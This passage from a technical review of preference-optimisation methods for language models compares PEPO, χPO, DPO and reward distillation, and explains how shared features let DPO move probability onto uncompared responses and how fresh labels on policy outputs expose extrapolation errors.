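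Computing the lowest probability for whole responses requires rejection sampling, in which one policy generates a response and the method accepts it with a probability that depends on how much the other policies agree. In the table above, the method would accept 55% of attempts. The acceptance rate can become very low for long responses, so the main experiments instead apply the minimum to each next token, but the theorem does not cover this per-token version.

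After training on UltraFeedback, PEPO's win rate against the starting model was 76.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with a supervised term. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. These figures compare each method at its best point in training, so they measure peak quality rather than resistance to decline. The training curves are better evidence of resistance. DPO's win rate rose for a few passes and then dropped, while PEPO's levelled off once the ensemble had two or three members. Some of PEPO's lead may come from combining several models, which often helps even without pessimism.

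Disagreement among its members gives PEPO some information that χPO and RPO lack, since it can separate unseen responses on which the labels support a consistent judgement from those on which they don't. But like any ensemble, PEPO can't correct an error that all its members share. It also doesn't produce a single trained model, so Barla and colleagues recommend it only as the last stage of training.

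### Borrowing an explicit reward

Reward distillation, which Fisch and colleagues proposed as a remedy for infinite margins, does bring in a judgement about unseen responses. It first trains an explicit reward model on the preference pairs. The policy then learns to match that model's margins instead of the labels, by minimising

( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β log [π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] + β log [π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] )².

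If a pair has one label and the reward model gives it a margin of 1.2, the policy's target is 1.2 rather than infinity. The distillation loss needs no label, so y₁ and y₂ can be any two responses, including ones that no rater has seen. Pairs that link an unseen response to the labelled ones remove part of the null space. Distilling only on the original pairs makes their margins finite but leaves every other response as unconstrained as before.

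For the new responses, the policy learns the reward model's own extrapolation, with all its errors. But developers can test the reward model on unfamiliar text and examine those errors before they train the policy. In the earlier comparisons, explicit rewards tended to extrapolate better than implicit ones to new wording, but not reliably to new subjects.

Fisch and colleagues also distil from several reward models at once, so that at least one is likely to be a reasonable proxy for raters' preferences. They require the policy to do well under the least favourable of these models. Song and colleagues describe this version as adding a KL term computed on the reference model's responses, which amounts to a supervised loss on those responses. Huang and colleagues therefore also apply their objection about convexity to it.

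### Changing what the data contains

None of these methods can detect when a good response is missing from the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* finds that the quality of the chosen responses matters far more than that of the rejected ones. Its theorem on responses outside the support implies that a policy without shared parameters can't learn to write a good response that appears in none of the pairs.

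Shared parameters can make up for the gap. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards depend on two features. The features are (1, 0) for y₁, (0.5, 0.5) for y₂ and (0, 1) for y₃, and raters compare only y₁ and y₂. Moving from y₁ to y₂ changes the features by exactly as much as moving from y₂ to y₃. If y₂ beats y₁ by 4.5, the model must conclude that y₃ beats y₂ by 4.5 too, and at β = 1 it gives y₃ a probability of 99%. Both training responses lose probability to a better one that nobody compared. (The printed example has the reward weights the other way round, which would make y₁ the best response.)

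A simulation by Song and colleagues confirmed the effect with 100 responses and 16 features. DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, while the probability of the preferred training responses fell. When they removed the shared features, DPO still moved probability to unseen responses, but regardless of their quality. The quality of the extrapolation therefore depended on the features, and no one could have learned from the labels on y₁ and y₂ alone that y₃ was terrible.

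New labels on the policy's own responses would reveal errors in the extrapolated reward. Suppose training has raised a response's probability from 10⁻⁴⁰ under the reference model to 0.9. If the current policy writes half the responses in a new batch of pairs, that response makes up 45% of the batch. The coverage coefficient of a policy that always writes it drops from 10⁴⁰ to 2.2, and a few comparisons with an older response are enough to show whether its high reward is justified. This method collects labels on the responses whose extrapolated rewards most affect the policy's output.

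This only works if the labels come from outside the policy. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, labels from the policy's own implicit reward helped much less than labels from an explicit one. Labels from people or a reliable checker are better evidence, but Huang and colleagues note that collecting such feedback during training is often too expensive, so they looked for a method that works with a fixed dataset.
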